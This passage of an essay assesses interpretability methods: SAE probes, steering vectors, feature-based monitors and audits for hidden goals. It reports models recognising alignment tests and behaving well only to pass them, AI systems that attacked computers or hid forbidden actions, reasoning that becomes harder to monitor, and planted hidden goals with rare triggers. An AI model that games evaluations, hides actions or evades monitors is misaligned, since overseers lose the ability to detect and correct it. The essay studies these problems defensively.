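*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this under three kinds of difficulty:

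- 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples;
- 19 proportions of positive examples, from 5% to 95%;
- 11 levels of label noise, with up to half the labels wrong.

In each case, the researchers chose the type of probe that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average test score under any of the three conditions. This comparison measures what SAEs add for someone who already has other methods, so SAE probes could still do best on some datasets. The label-noise test is the weakest of the three, because the noise also corrupts the validation data used to choose between probes.

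One likely reason for the result is that the direction that best separates the two classes may lie partly in the SAE's reconstruction error, which a linear probe can use but an SAE probe can't.

The alternative can be very simple. One probe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* needs no fitting beyond two averages. It scores an activation x by

cos(x, μ₊) − cos(x, μ₋)

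where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), an activation of (2, 1) scores 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, so it counts as positive.

DeepMind's researchers predicted that SAE probes would generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of data, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust. Nanda and colleagues report that this was mostly false. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

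These results apply when the researcher already knows what to look for. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

### What has worked

The DeepMind team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from an activation to change behaviour. Subtracting it made the model less aware that it was in a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

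SAEs did no better than this simple vector. Nanda and colleagues also warn that side effects are hard to rule out, since merely disrupting the model might make it misbehave too. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length would help to test whether disruption alone explains the misbehavior.

Audits of models with planted flaws are a more controlled test, because someone knows the right answer. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Nanda and colleagues list extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which SAEs have proved useful. But a goal planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, and auditors who expect a flaw may search longer than those who don't.

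Other successes concern training data. Ai2, which publishes its models' training data and tools, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that estimated which demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, removed them, and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Both projects tested their explanations by checking whether acting on them improved the model.

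### How much understanding to aim for

Nanda and colleagues see some value in full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but argue that researchers should judge it by its practical results too. They doubt it will succeed soon, because SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Their best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves, and a task with a measurable outcome can expose their mistakes.

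But a user can't tell from a good score on a set of tasks whether the method will work on the next one. Adolfi and co-authors take a different approach in *Reliable interpretability requires integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts*, which proposes two lines of work. The first is to model interpretability problems mathematically and use parameterized complexity to find which properties make them hard. The second is to design heuristics and test them while varying such properties in a controlled way.

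Researchers could build networks with one, two or five backup components for the same behaviour and record when a circuit search starts to miss them. A user who knew how much redundancy a model had could then tell whether to trust the search. But nobody may know how much redundancy a large language model has, and measuring it could be as hard as finding the circuit. Knowing that the search fails with two backups would still help, because a user could check for that case specifically.

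Sceptics doubt that either programme can explain systems this complex from their parts. AI Frontiers compares the attempt to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule. It adds that a model whose weights take up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation that fits in a paragraph, and that shortening the explanation would lose the edge cases, where many of the risks are. As evidence of a poor record, it notes that DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

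Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This argument is only partly convincing, because full access to a network makes experiments easier, but the hardness results apply even to someone who can read every weight.

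His broader advice, to judge claims one by one, is more persuasive. The argument about terabytes counts against explaining a whole model, but an explanation of one refusal can be short even if the model is large. AI Frontiers itself recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 is one such tool, so the sceptics object to starting from small parts rather than to looking inside models at all.

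Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has produced nothing. He points out that the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of language model. He concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, they didn't use circuits or features to find or fix it. Potts wrote this in August 2025, before the work on Sonnet 4.5, which comes closer to the success he was looking for.

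The most optimistic recent argument is that neurons have fewer unrelated jobs than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

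If he is right, the SAE step and its errors may often be unnecessary. Even if we knew what each neuron does, we still wouldn't know how they work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also questions whether the result holds for the unpublished architectures of the leading laboratories. According to the post, one original aim of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet, and a description based on the text someone happened to test may not do that.

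### What the laboratories chose in 2026

Anthropic has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that working out what models are thinking was of "overriding importance", and its interpretability team long aimed at a full account of how models work. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

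One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become harder for people to monitor. Another reason is that investigators want to know what models were "thinking" during a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions.

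The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These decisions show that laboratories need interpretability tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work.

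### Using a feature as a monitor

Suppose a company finds a feature that is active when users ask for help with malware, and uses it to flag those conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, a million conversations contain 100. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other conversations, about one flag in 12 would be correct.

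Whether one in 12 is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. It may be fine if the flag starts a second automated check, but not if it closes the user's account.

The company also needs enough positive examples to measure the detection rate. If the probe catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. A handful of examples may be enough to train a probe, but not to show how often it will miss something.

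The next step is to run a linear probe and a text classifier on the same conversations. The feature can be worth keeping even if it does worse alone. If the text classifier catches 80 of 100 requests and the feature catches 50, including 15 of the 20 that the classifier missed, the two together catch 95. The company would then have to check that the additional catches justify the extra false alarms.

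Finally, the test data should cover ways real use might differ, such as other languages, long conversations and disguised requests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat conversations but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. The company should also repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model.

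If the monitor passes, the company can use it for as long as the feature correlates with malware. The company doesn't need to know whether the feature is the model's only representation of malware, or whether the model uses the feature at all.

### Claiming that a mechanism is absent

Suppose the company wants to say that its model has no mechanism for deceiving evaluators. Orgad and colleagues argue that outside testing alone can't establish this, and question whether anyone could credibly claim it without understanding how the model makes decisions. That seems right, but current methods for looking inside the model can't establish the claim either. It covers every part of the network and every input, so one overlooked mechanism would make it false. Weaknesses that are tolerable in a monitor are therefore serious here.

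| Weakness | Effect on a monitor | Effect on a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE has no feature for part of the behaviour | The monitor misses some cases, and labelled tests show how many | The mechanism may lie in what the SAE leaves out |
| Another random seed gives different features | The company keeps whichever feature tests best | Another run may reveal what this one missed |
| The network has backup components | Often harmless | Disabling the known route may leave another working |
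| A rare trigger activates the behaviour | The monitor may miss a small share of cases | The behaviour may never appear in testing |

Rare triggers are especially hard to find by testing. If one prompt in a million sets off a behaviour, a test on 3,000 random prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. A formal proof could cover the untested inputs, but existing verifiers can't handle a whole language model of this size.

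The best available evidence is probably a search by a team that has shown it can find such mechanisms. Suppose we initially put the chance of a hidden goal at 10%, and the auditors find 80% of the goals that others plant in similar models. If they never report a goal in a clean model and they find nothing in this one, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. But they may find a smaller share of goals that arise naturally, and tests with planted goals don't measure that share. If it is only 30%, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 7%.

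An honest report would therefore describe the search, give the number of planted flaws of each kind that the same team found and missed, and state that the team found none in this model. The company can also make its decision depend less on the model having no flaws, by limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, in the near term he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.
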